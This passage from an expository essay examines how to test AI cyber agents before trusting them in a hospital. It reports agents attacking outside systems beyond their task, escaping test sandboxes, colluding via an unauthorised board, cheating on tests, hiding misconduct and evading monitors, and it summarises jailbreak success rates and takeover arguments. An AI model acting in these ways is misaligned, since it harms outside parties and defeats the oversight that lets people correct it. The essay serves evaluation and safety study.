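The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. The secrecy makes the figures hard to check, although publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers. An ordinary explanation for the low number of repairs is that people have to do much of the work.

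Much of the internet relies on encryption software from the OpenSSL project. By the project's own account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, its security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month in 2026. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a published entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. An engineer also had to read and answer the others, which could take longer than the real flaws because it is often harder to show that nobody can exploit something than to show that somebody can.

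AI systems can also write fixes. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026) reports that Google's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, but the maintainers still had to decide whether to accept them. Even an accepted fix doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it. IBM and Red Hat point out in Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* that each organisation has to identify its affected systems, test the fix and deploy it. Testing alone takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages, according to Help Net Security. It is needed partly because a fix that checks incoming messages more strictly may reject some that used to work, such as orders from an old laboratory machine.

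A well-staffed project can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The repair counts therefore depend heavily on who maintains the software, so a hospital should not use them to rank AI models.

### Attacking a simulated network

An intruder usually needs more than one flaw, because an attack has to move between machines. Testers study this on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, a corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

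In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

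Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate of about 45%, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence. The first version never completed it, and the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The range leaves out most of what a defender does. The model starts with access to a network that has no defensive tools and nobody watching for intruders, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. If a defender had a 10% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, independently of the others, an attacker would finish unnoticed only about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.034). A model that completes every attempt on an undefended range might rarely succeed against even a fairly inattentive defender. AISI concludes that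 Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that AISI cannot tell from this test whether it could attack well-defended ones. The institute plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

A hospital could learn from these results that a neglected network is in danger. The model only attacks on this range, so the results do not show that the same model would be a good defender.

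### Noticing intruders and recovering

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hephaestus*, name two benchmarks closer to a defender's work. The Cyber Defense Benchmark covers open-ended defence, and OpenSec examines whether an agent's confidence fits the evidence when the evidence is adversarial, as it would be if an intruder could edit the hospital's logs. Li and colleagues argue that credible evaluation in this field needs replicas, ranges and evidence that others can audit, and that a single benchmark score is not enough.

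A test score can mislead partly because intrusions are rare. Suppose the hospital's network produces a million log entries a day, ten of which come from an intruder. A detector flags 99% of the intruder's entries and only 0.1% of the ordinary ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, it would be right more than 99% of the time. On the hospital's network, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day along with about ten real ones, and the technicians might soon stop reading them. The test needs to use the same proportions as the network and count the alarms people have to investigate as well as the intrusions detected.

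Recovery is also difficult to score because, after an attack, a system must be in a correct and consistent state as well as running. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) observes that most systems that "heal" themselves only restart a failed process or move work to another machine. A repair that keeps a program running can be worse than a crash, for instance if it lets the attacker past an authorisation check. Each program also has its own rules about what is safe to change, so success in repairing one is limited evidence about another.

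The hospital could test recovery on its replica by altering some pharmacy records, waiting two weeks and then staging a visible attack. An agent that restored last night's backup would get the pharmacy running quickly but leave the altered records in place. Restoring a backup from before the alterations would remove them but also lose two weeks of prescriptions. A good score should include how many records are correct afterwards, how many the agent lost and how long the repair took. The testers can calculate all of this because they have a complete list of the alterations, which nobody would have after a real attack.

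### How many flaws are left?

An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so a defender has to leave none. Lohn includes this among nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, but he also lists nine for defenders, one of which is that attackers must get through all the defences. A flaw in the hospital's waiting-room display is far less useful to an intruder if the display cannot exchange data with the pumps. Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall. Either way, the usable flaws that remain endanger the hospital, and counting the flaws found does not measure them.

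The number of reported flaws can rise while security improves. FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026) reports that submissions to the CVE catalogue rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Some of that increase may reflect better searching. For example, Google used language models to extend its fuzzing and found a flaw in OpenSSL that may have been there for two decades. This discovery raised the count by one, but it made the software safer once people installed the fix.

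Planted flaws provide a way to estimate the remainder. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's pharmacy software plants 50 flaws in a copy and gives it to the agent, which finds 40 of them and also 120 genuine flaws. The agent found 80% of the planted flaws. If it is equally good at finding genuine ones, then 120 is 80% of the total, so there were 150 and 30 remain. In general, if the agent finds s of S planted flaws and n genuine ones, the estimated number of genuine flaws is

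N ≈ n × S/s.

The estimate is rough. With 40 successes out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's recall runs from about 66% to 90%, which would leave between 13 and 61 genuine flaws undetected. If the agent had found all 50, the formula would give zero remaining flaws, but by the rule of three the agent could still be missing up to 6% of the genuine flaws, or about eight. The supplier could plant more flaws to narrow the range.

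A larger number would not help if the planted flaws were easier to find than the genuine ones. Suppose the software has 200 genuine flaws, 100 easy to find and 100 hard, and the agent finds 95 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones. It has found 115 and missed 85. If the supplier planted only easy flaws, the agent would find about 95% of them, and the formula would give an estimate of 121 genuine flaws, with only six remaining.

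The formula produces an implausibly low estimate for the AI Cyber Challenge. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and, by DARPA's count, 18 genuine ones. The formula therefore gives a total of 21 genuine flaws, which would leave only three unfound in 54 million lines of code. The planted flaws had to be reachable through test programs that the organisers supplied, and 30 of the 63 were in tasks that pointed the systems to a recent change, whereas genuine flaws can be anywhere. Recall also differed between kinds of planted flaw. Combining DARPA's total with the analysis by Zhang and colleagues implies that the systems found 32 of the 34 flaws that an ordinary fuzzer could find, but only 22 of the other 29.

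The challenge also credited a find only when some input made the program visibly misbehave. NOVA, an AI system from the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects in 2026, and only 8% were of the kinds that fuzzers handle well. Most of the others never cause a crash. For example, a program might check who a user is but not whether that user may see a particular record. Help Net Security notes that the company named none of the projects, so outsiders cannot verify the figures. But if the proportions are even roughly right, planted flaws that cause crashes are a poor sample of the flaws in a hospital's software.

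The supplier could choose better flaws to plant by copying the kinds that people have recently found in similar software and estimating recall separately for each kind. It still could not plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of.

Another method estimates the total number of flaws by comparing two independent searches, without planting any. Ecologists estimate the fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Say one agent finds 60 flaws and another finds 50, with 40 in common. The second agent found two-thirds of the first agent's flaws, so its 50 should be about two-thirds of the total, or 75. Together the agents have found 70, so about five remain.

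This works only if the two searches are independent. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the project's private security mailing list almost unmanageable because different researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Two agents built on the same model would probably also miss many of the same flaws. Their results would overlap so much that the formula would put the number of remaining flaws near zero, even if many remained.

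A later search with a better tool gives some idea of the real flaws an earlier search missed. heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI* reports that Mozilla found 22 security flaws in Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 before finding another 271 with Mythos Preview. If those 271 were already in the code and both searches covered the same parts of it, the first search found at most 22 of 293, or about 7.5%. It could have missed the rest even if both searches had perfect precision, meaning that every flaw they reported was real.

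Mozilla had long accepted that it could never reduce exploitable flaws to zero, and had tried instead to make attacks very expensive. After the second search, Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer for Firefox, said that the defects were finite and that defenders could "finally find them all". Any one version of Firefox contains a finite number of flaws, though each release can add more. But a search that finds nothing could mean either that no flaws are left or that the tool cannot detect those that remain. Nobody can work out what share of the flaws the Mythos search found until a better search has covered the same code.

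## Can tests show how a system will behave once it is trusted?

An agent that can find flaws in the hospital's pharmacy software can also find them in the supplier's server. The hospital cannot tell from the number of flaws the agent finds whether it would leave that server alone. That depends on the agent's disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it has several options, including some that nobody has authorised.

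A system's disposition matters more as its ability grows. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached their target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with the newer model cost $168. No person or AI system responded to the attacks, and a fault in the simulated router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, an agent this skilled could probably get around many of the restrictions a hospital might impose, so the hospital would depend heavily on the agent not trying.

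### Does the agent stay within its limits?

Before OpenAI released Astra, AISI tested the model's disposition in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so the test put no real system at risk. AISI ran the test without Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

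A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software the target relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked it to attack outsiders. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

This establishes an existence claim, that Astra sometimes attacks systems outside its task under these conditions. It does not mean that a hospital's agent would overstep 29.2% of the time, because AISI had chosen conditions likely to bring out the behaviour. Suppose a share q of the agent's tasks resembles those conditions, and the agent oversteps in a share r of them. The overall rate from this cause is

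q × r.

AISI's test estimates r but provides no information about q, which depends on how often the hospital gives its agent a nearly impossible task and leaves a forbidden route open. If r is 0.292 and the agent handles one task an hour, it will overstep two or three times a year if q is one in 1,000, but about once in 390 years if q is one in a million.

The instructions also affect r. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published at launch, includes results from AISI's pre-release testing. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly excluded it. The first result is a rate of 12%, well below the 29.2%, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the test or different definitions of failure. Still, the two counts suggest that one clear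 sentence made a large difference. The hospital should include such a sentence, but with 2 failures in 500 the true rate could still be as high as 1.4%, and the sentence would not cover limits that nobody thought to write down.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. A hospital's help desk also sends automatic replies, so the hospital would need to make sure its agent never mistook one for a technician's consent.

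OpenAI ran its own tests of whether models respect restrictions. The table shows four of them alongside AISI's.

| What the tester counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed a supply-chain attack on outsiders | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacked a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get around a warning or an access block | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
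| OpenAI: caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did better than Sol in all four of OpenAI's tests but much worse in AISI's. Ability may explain part of this, because AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so a model that tried and failed would look better behaved than one that succeeded. Astra may also have learned to respect the kinds of limit in OpenAI's tests but not those in AISI's. OpenAI did not train Astra on planted targets like those in its test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. OpenAI warns that the zero for planted targets is limited evidence about other situations, since the test used only two planted services in unusually hard exercises.

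A hospital therefore cannot rely on a general score for staying within limits. It would need to test the limits that matter to it, such as those on access to patients' files and suppliers' servers, and count attempts to cross them as well as successes.

### Can somebody talk it out of its duty?

A message may cause an agent to overstep even if it would never do so unprompted. Official evaluators have found this weakness in every system they have reported on, although it is getting harder to exploit. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of AISI's tests. Testers could still get around every system's safeguards, but the time they needed to find a general way to do so rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly 40-fold.

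OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a way past the protections of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. Their method worked about half the time. Results like these refute the claim that no message can manipulate the systems tested. They don't refute the same claim about a newer system, but they are a good reason to doubt it.

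Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's automated tests with hostile instructions hidden in outside material, compared with 96.23% for Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker making independent attempts would have an even chance of success within about 330 attempts, and about a 3% chance within 15. The security company Gray Swan, using attacks from its own collection, estimated the chance of success within 15 attempts at 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Astra did better than Sol in both tests, but the estimate of the remaining risk depends on whose attacks the tester uses.

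### When the test itself is dangerous

Long before these models existed, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argued in *The AGI Containment Problem* that testing a system with human-level intelligence may be neither safe nor reliable. They imagined a system trained only to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have used bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to the highest number the game can store. A capable system might do the same, then look for flaws in the software that runs the game, and then in the server underneath, because each step could raise the score further. It could escape onto a network while still aiming only for a high score.

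Babcock and colleagues think many different goals would lead to similar behaviour. A system that knows it is being tested has a reason to pass even if it lacks the property the tester is looking for, which makes a pass unreliable. It also has a reason to take control of the test environment, which makes the test unsafe. Testers would have to test a system to find out whether it is safe to test.

They proposed a secure container for such tests. It should block every unintended connection, protect the logs from the system under test, stop the test if the system explores where it shouldn't, and keep systems in simultaneous tests from communicating with each other. It should also let testers reproduce a run exactly and restore the hardware afterwards. In 2016 no available software met all these requirements.

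Ten years later, several test environments failed in ways the paper had described. One was the cybersecurity evaluation from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, much like the Mario example.

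Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during exercises built by the same partner. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

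AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Another left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so these tests were not isolated from each other either.

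The programmer Simon Willison was not at all surprised by AISI's result, because the agents had open internet access and no cyber classifiers. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents which uses of that access were allowed. In some runs, faulty instructions also implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, though AISI notes that some of the behaviour occurred even when the agent had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. These conditions make the incident weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. But a hospital will also make configuration errors, and it cannot list every forbidden action.

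The incidents support Babcock and colleagues' warning about the danger of testing more strongly than some of their predictions about systems' goals. They expected many systems to try to copy themselves to other computers. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that Claude had any goal beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide the evidence. In AISI's case, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it, but it was still trying to solve the exercise.

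Containment also makes a test less realistic. Babcock and colleagues mention a proposal to let a system answer only a few multiple-choice questions, which would be safe but would make the system much less useful and harder to study. The hospital could test an agent most safely in a replica with no outside connections, but the agent would never have to choose whether to enter a supplier's server. The hospital could also simulate the supplier, but the simulation would have to be convincing.

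### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is probably being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6%.

More recent figures are higher in some tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (whether its aims and conduct match what its developers intend),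 because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing.

A simple model shows why. Suppose an agent oversteps in a share r of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share a of the tests. The tester will then measure a rate of

(1 − a)r.

If the agent recognises half the tests, the measured rate is half the real one. By the rule of three, the upper limit after 3,000 clean runs is then one in 500 instead of one in 1,000, because only 1,500 of the runs count. If the agent recognises every test, the clean runs provide no information about r. The hospital cannot simply correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. System cards count only what the model writes, so they could miss some of these cases.

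Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents in a simulation and ran models through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run where these models took such an action, their reasoning described the situation as fake in some way, which was correct. A model that causes harm in a situation it recognizes as fake may behave differently when people could get hurt.

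The incidents on the real internet show that this explanation has limits. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had attacked real targets by mistake. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation after more thorough work. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

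The researchers also showed single pieces of that evidence to other copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever allowed it to continue with the task. A model's written statement that "this is only a test" is therefore poor evidence of why it acted as it did.

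Models can notice many clues that they are being tested. AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A replica of a hospital would also contain clues, such as patients who never telephone or a supplier who always replies within a second.

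A system that recognises a test could also deliberately underperform, so a low score does not always show a lack of ability.

### Scoring a model that cheats

A model can also score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat, which it defines as going outside the scope of the task, for example by exploiting the test environment. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their reasoning often did not mention it. The Decoder lists the rates for five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests, which ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

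Cheating on this scale can greatly change a measure of ability. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

How to score a run in which a model cheated depends on the purpose of the test. Counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as a success measures what the model can achieve by any means, which is useful to know about an attacker. For a hospital that wants a maintenance agent, a run is clearly a failure if the agent disables the safety check that was blocking an update. The hospital should also record the cheating separately, because it is direct evidence of the agent's disposition.

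### Why good behaviour in tests can mislead

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, compares testing AI with testing cars in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes. A crash test gives a fairly good indication of what will happen in a real crash, and if a problem slips through, the manufacturer can recall the car. Karnofsky gives four reasons why testing advanced AI may not work this way.

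He names one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping programme. Suppose a developer finds deceptive behaviour in a model, changes the training and then sees less deception. The model may have become more honest, but the test results would also improve if it had become better at deceiving people or had learned to deceive them only when they are unlikely to find out.

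Another problem is named after King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how his daughters behaved while he still had power over them. A system may behave well while people can modify it or shut it down, and differently once they can't. Karnofsky compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which turned on their emission controls during laboratory tests and produced up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and by understanding the device that produced the false readings. But nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take power from people to see what it does.

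His other two reasons concern systems that do not exist yet. The first is that experiments on today's models may reveal little about more capable ones, much as experiments on mice can mislead doctors about people. This reason is partly out of date, because he was writing about systems too weak to deceive and manipulate people, and the July incidents included deception and manipulation. The second is that systems far more capable than any person might behave in ways nobody can predict.

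*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a stronger argument. It says that developers must make a superintelligent system safe before it can kill everyone, and their methods must keep working once it can. The decisive situation differs from every earlier one because only then does the system have that option. The supplement compares this to trying out a colleague, Bob, as the mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army.

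Testers could try to convince a weaker system that it had a real chance to seize power. According to the supplement, this test would differ from the real case, where testers could not fool the system and it would have a weapon it had built and understood instead of a fake one. Applying the result to the real case would require a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and that theory would be untested.

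The argument is sound for a setting that is both new and irreversible, because no earlier observation can guarantee what happens there. Earlier observations can still provide some evidence. If a system misuses none of ten increasingly realistic opportunities to abuse power, that is some evidence about the eleventh, although how much depends on whether the system could tell that the first ten were fake. The argument also applies less strongly to most of what a hospital does. A hospital can survive the misuse of one administrator's password if it has backups that the agent cannot reach and technicians who can disconnect the agent. It should be much more cautious about any permission that would let the agent remove those protections.

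### Testing closer to real use

Pre-release tests can miss serious problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as the incidents did. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks designed to teach the model to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse for alignment, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

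More realistic tests should help. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had Astra produce a new last step. A language model simulated the responses of Astra's tools. Another model then tried to pick the original from each pair and chose Astra's version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of the tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, a difference that chance would rarely produce. In one case, somebody asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret credential and used it to read messages on Slack, the company's chat system, without asking permission. The hospital fears this behaviour from an agent that holds an administrator's password. At a rate of one flag in about 1,600 tasks, an agent that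 handled one task an hour would be flagged five or six times a year.

This method starts from real work, which reduces the problem of choosing representative tasks, but it does not remove evaluation awareness. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, so awareness that appears in the reasoning does not explain the improvement. The simulation also covers only the last step of past tasks, whereas the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

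Staged deployment gives a system real work but limits the damage it can do. The hospital could let its agent watch for a month, then propose actions for technicians to approve, then maintain the visitors' wireless network, and only later move on to the pharmacy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for a move toward staged deployment. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only in the monitored use that followed.

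Each stage gives the hospital evidence that a replica could not. But each stage also gives the agent a new permission, so its behavior at one stage is only indirect evidence of how it will behave at the next. An agent that behaves well because technicians approve its actions would pass every supervised stage, and the hospital would learn how it acts without approval only after the technicians stopped checking.

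Monitoring therefore has to continue after the final stage. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors built to block sandbox escapes caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. In another incident, however, removing the reasoning would probably have made the same monitor miss the attack, because it relied on what the model had written about the harm.

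A hospital could run one monitor that sees the agent's reasoning and one that doesn't. OpenAI does something similar in its tests, but it found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. Many forbidden actions also leave traces outside the model, such as an entry in an access log. A monitor that checks the log only afterwards can detect that the agent opened a patient's file, but it can't stop the agent from reading it.

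## Can an examiner who understands less than the system check it?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. No known method lets an ordinary computer find the two prime factors of a very large number in a reasonable time, but the same computer can easily multiply two proposed factors to check that they produce the number. If the hospital's agent becomes better at its work than any technician, the hospital will need checks like this.

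A good example involves matrices, which are square tables of numbers. By the ordinary method, multiplying two tables A and B with 1,000 rows and columns each takes a billion multiplications. Suppose somebody claims that the product is C. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a random column r of zeros and ones, then compare

A(Br) with Cr.

Multiplying a table by a column takes only a million multiplications, so the whole comparison takes three million. The two results always agree if C is the true product, and agree at most half the time if it is wrong.

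*Lecture 13* (Rao, 2023) gives the proof. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The check misses the error only if every number in Dr is zero. The number in row i is zero only if the coin toss for position j has one particular value, which the other tosses determine. A fair coin gives that value at most half the time.

Each further round uses new coin tosses, so the probability that all k rounds miss the error is at most 2⁻ᵏ (Raskhodnikova, *Randomness in Computing*, 2022). With twenty rounds, it is at most 1 in 1,048,576, and the check takes about 6% of the work of multiplying the tables.

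This guarantee is much stronger than the one the hospital gets from 300 clean test runs, which an attacker can get around by choosing other inputs. The randomness comes from the examiner's coin tosses, so the bound holds even if an enemy chooses the wrong answer that is hardest to detect, as long as he doesn't know the tosses in advance. If he did, he could choose a wrong C that passes.

### Questioning a more powerful system

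An interactive proof extends this idea to a conversation. A weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The protocol must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover, however clever, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability.

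Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, retells a textbook example. A colour-blind woman holds two wallets that look identical to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, and asks him which is which. If the wallets were the same colour, he could only guess, and he would get all 20 of 20 rounds right less than once in a million attempts. Twenty correct answers in a row therefore convince her that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

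For harder claims, the verifier can use the fact that one lie requires others. Suppose a prover claims that exactly 6,214 of a million log entries came from a certain address, and a second prover disagrees. The verifier asks both for separate totals for the first and second halves of the log. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. The verifier picks a half they disagree about and repeats the question. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single entry, and the verifier can settle the dispute by reading only that entry.

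Classical results show that an interactive proof with one prover exists for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long. With two provers that cannot communicate, the verifier can also check their answers against each other. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), the verifier can then confirm a computation of T steps while exchanging a number of bits that grows only as a power of the logarithm of T.

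Carlson proposed using these methods to establish that an AGI is safe. The AGI would be the prover, a person or an earlier, weaker AGI would be the verifier, and the claim would concern a property such as alignment with human values. Because soundness holds even against provers of unlimited power, the verifier would not need to be as intelligent as the AGI it questioned.

### The property has to be stated first

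Carlson lists four requirements. Somebody must identify the property, find a proof method that applies to it, represent it in a form the method can use, and supply suitable random numbers. The third requirement matters most. Freivalds' check works because "C is the product of A and B" has an exact mathematical meaning, but the hospital has no exact mathematical definition of "the agent acts in our interest".

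One of Carlson's own examples illustrates the difficulty. It represents a robot's decision procedure as a tree and assigns a prime number to each kind of step. A route through the tree then becomes a product of primes. A route with the steps 2, 3, 3 and 31 has the number

2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558.

The number 31 stands for the step "Is task ethical?" Anyone can factor 558 and confirm that the route included this step, but they cannot tell from the factors whether the robot answered the question correctly, which is the difficult part. Carlson acknowledges that people cannot yet, in general, describe ethical axioms precisely, and that without a precise description these methods could make unethical behaviour less likely but would not prove safety.

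The procedure also assumes that the AGI's behaviour follows from such a tree. A neural network does not come with one, so someone would have to show that the tree describes what the network does.

Carlson suggests that the verifier could test randomly chosen behaviours, and gives 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as an example of how small the error could become. Repeated tests reduce the error this quickly only if each one has a good chance of exposing a false claim. In Freivalds' check, a wrong product fails for at least half of all possible columns, but a hundred random situations would almost certainly miss an agent's rare misbehaviour. Proof systems avoid this problem by rewriting a claim so that one small error causes failures almost everywhere, but this again requires an exact mathematical claim.

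Many of the hospital's questions also depend on somebody's judgement, such as whether a log entry looks suspicious. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations that consult a person or a database whose workings the verifier cannot inspect. It cites a proof that no efficient single-prover method can verify all such computations. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

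They therefore construct proofs for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the judgements change. Suppose an agent has classified 10,000 alerts and reports that 70% were harmless, and the hospital only wants to know whether at least half were. For fewer than half to be harmless, more than 2,000 classifications would have to be wrong. In that case, a technician who checked 20 at random would find at least one error about 99% of the time. Their protocols are more complicated, because the verifier must also confirm that the prover consulted the right sources about the right questions.

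Most security claims are not robust in this sense. If the agent reports that none of the 10,000 alerts came from an intruder, one wrong classification makes the report false, and 20 random checks would find the error only 0.2% of the time. A weak examiner can therefore use a few random checks to test a claim about most alerts, but has no similarly quick way to test a claim about all of them.

### Models that supply their own proofs

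When a property can be stated exactly, a developer can train a model to prove that each of its answers is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such models self-proving. The model gives an answer, and a short verification program sends the model queries, then accepts or rejects the answer. People write the program and prove it sound, so a user has to trust the program but not the model.

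The definition combines two guarantees. A model is β-self-proving if it convinces the verifier on a share β of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. This is an average, so the model may still fail on unusual inputs. The second guarantee, soundness, is that for every input, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. A β-self-proving model must therefore be correct on at least a share β − s of inputs from that distribution. More usefully, someone with a particular question can check the answer to it.

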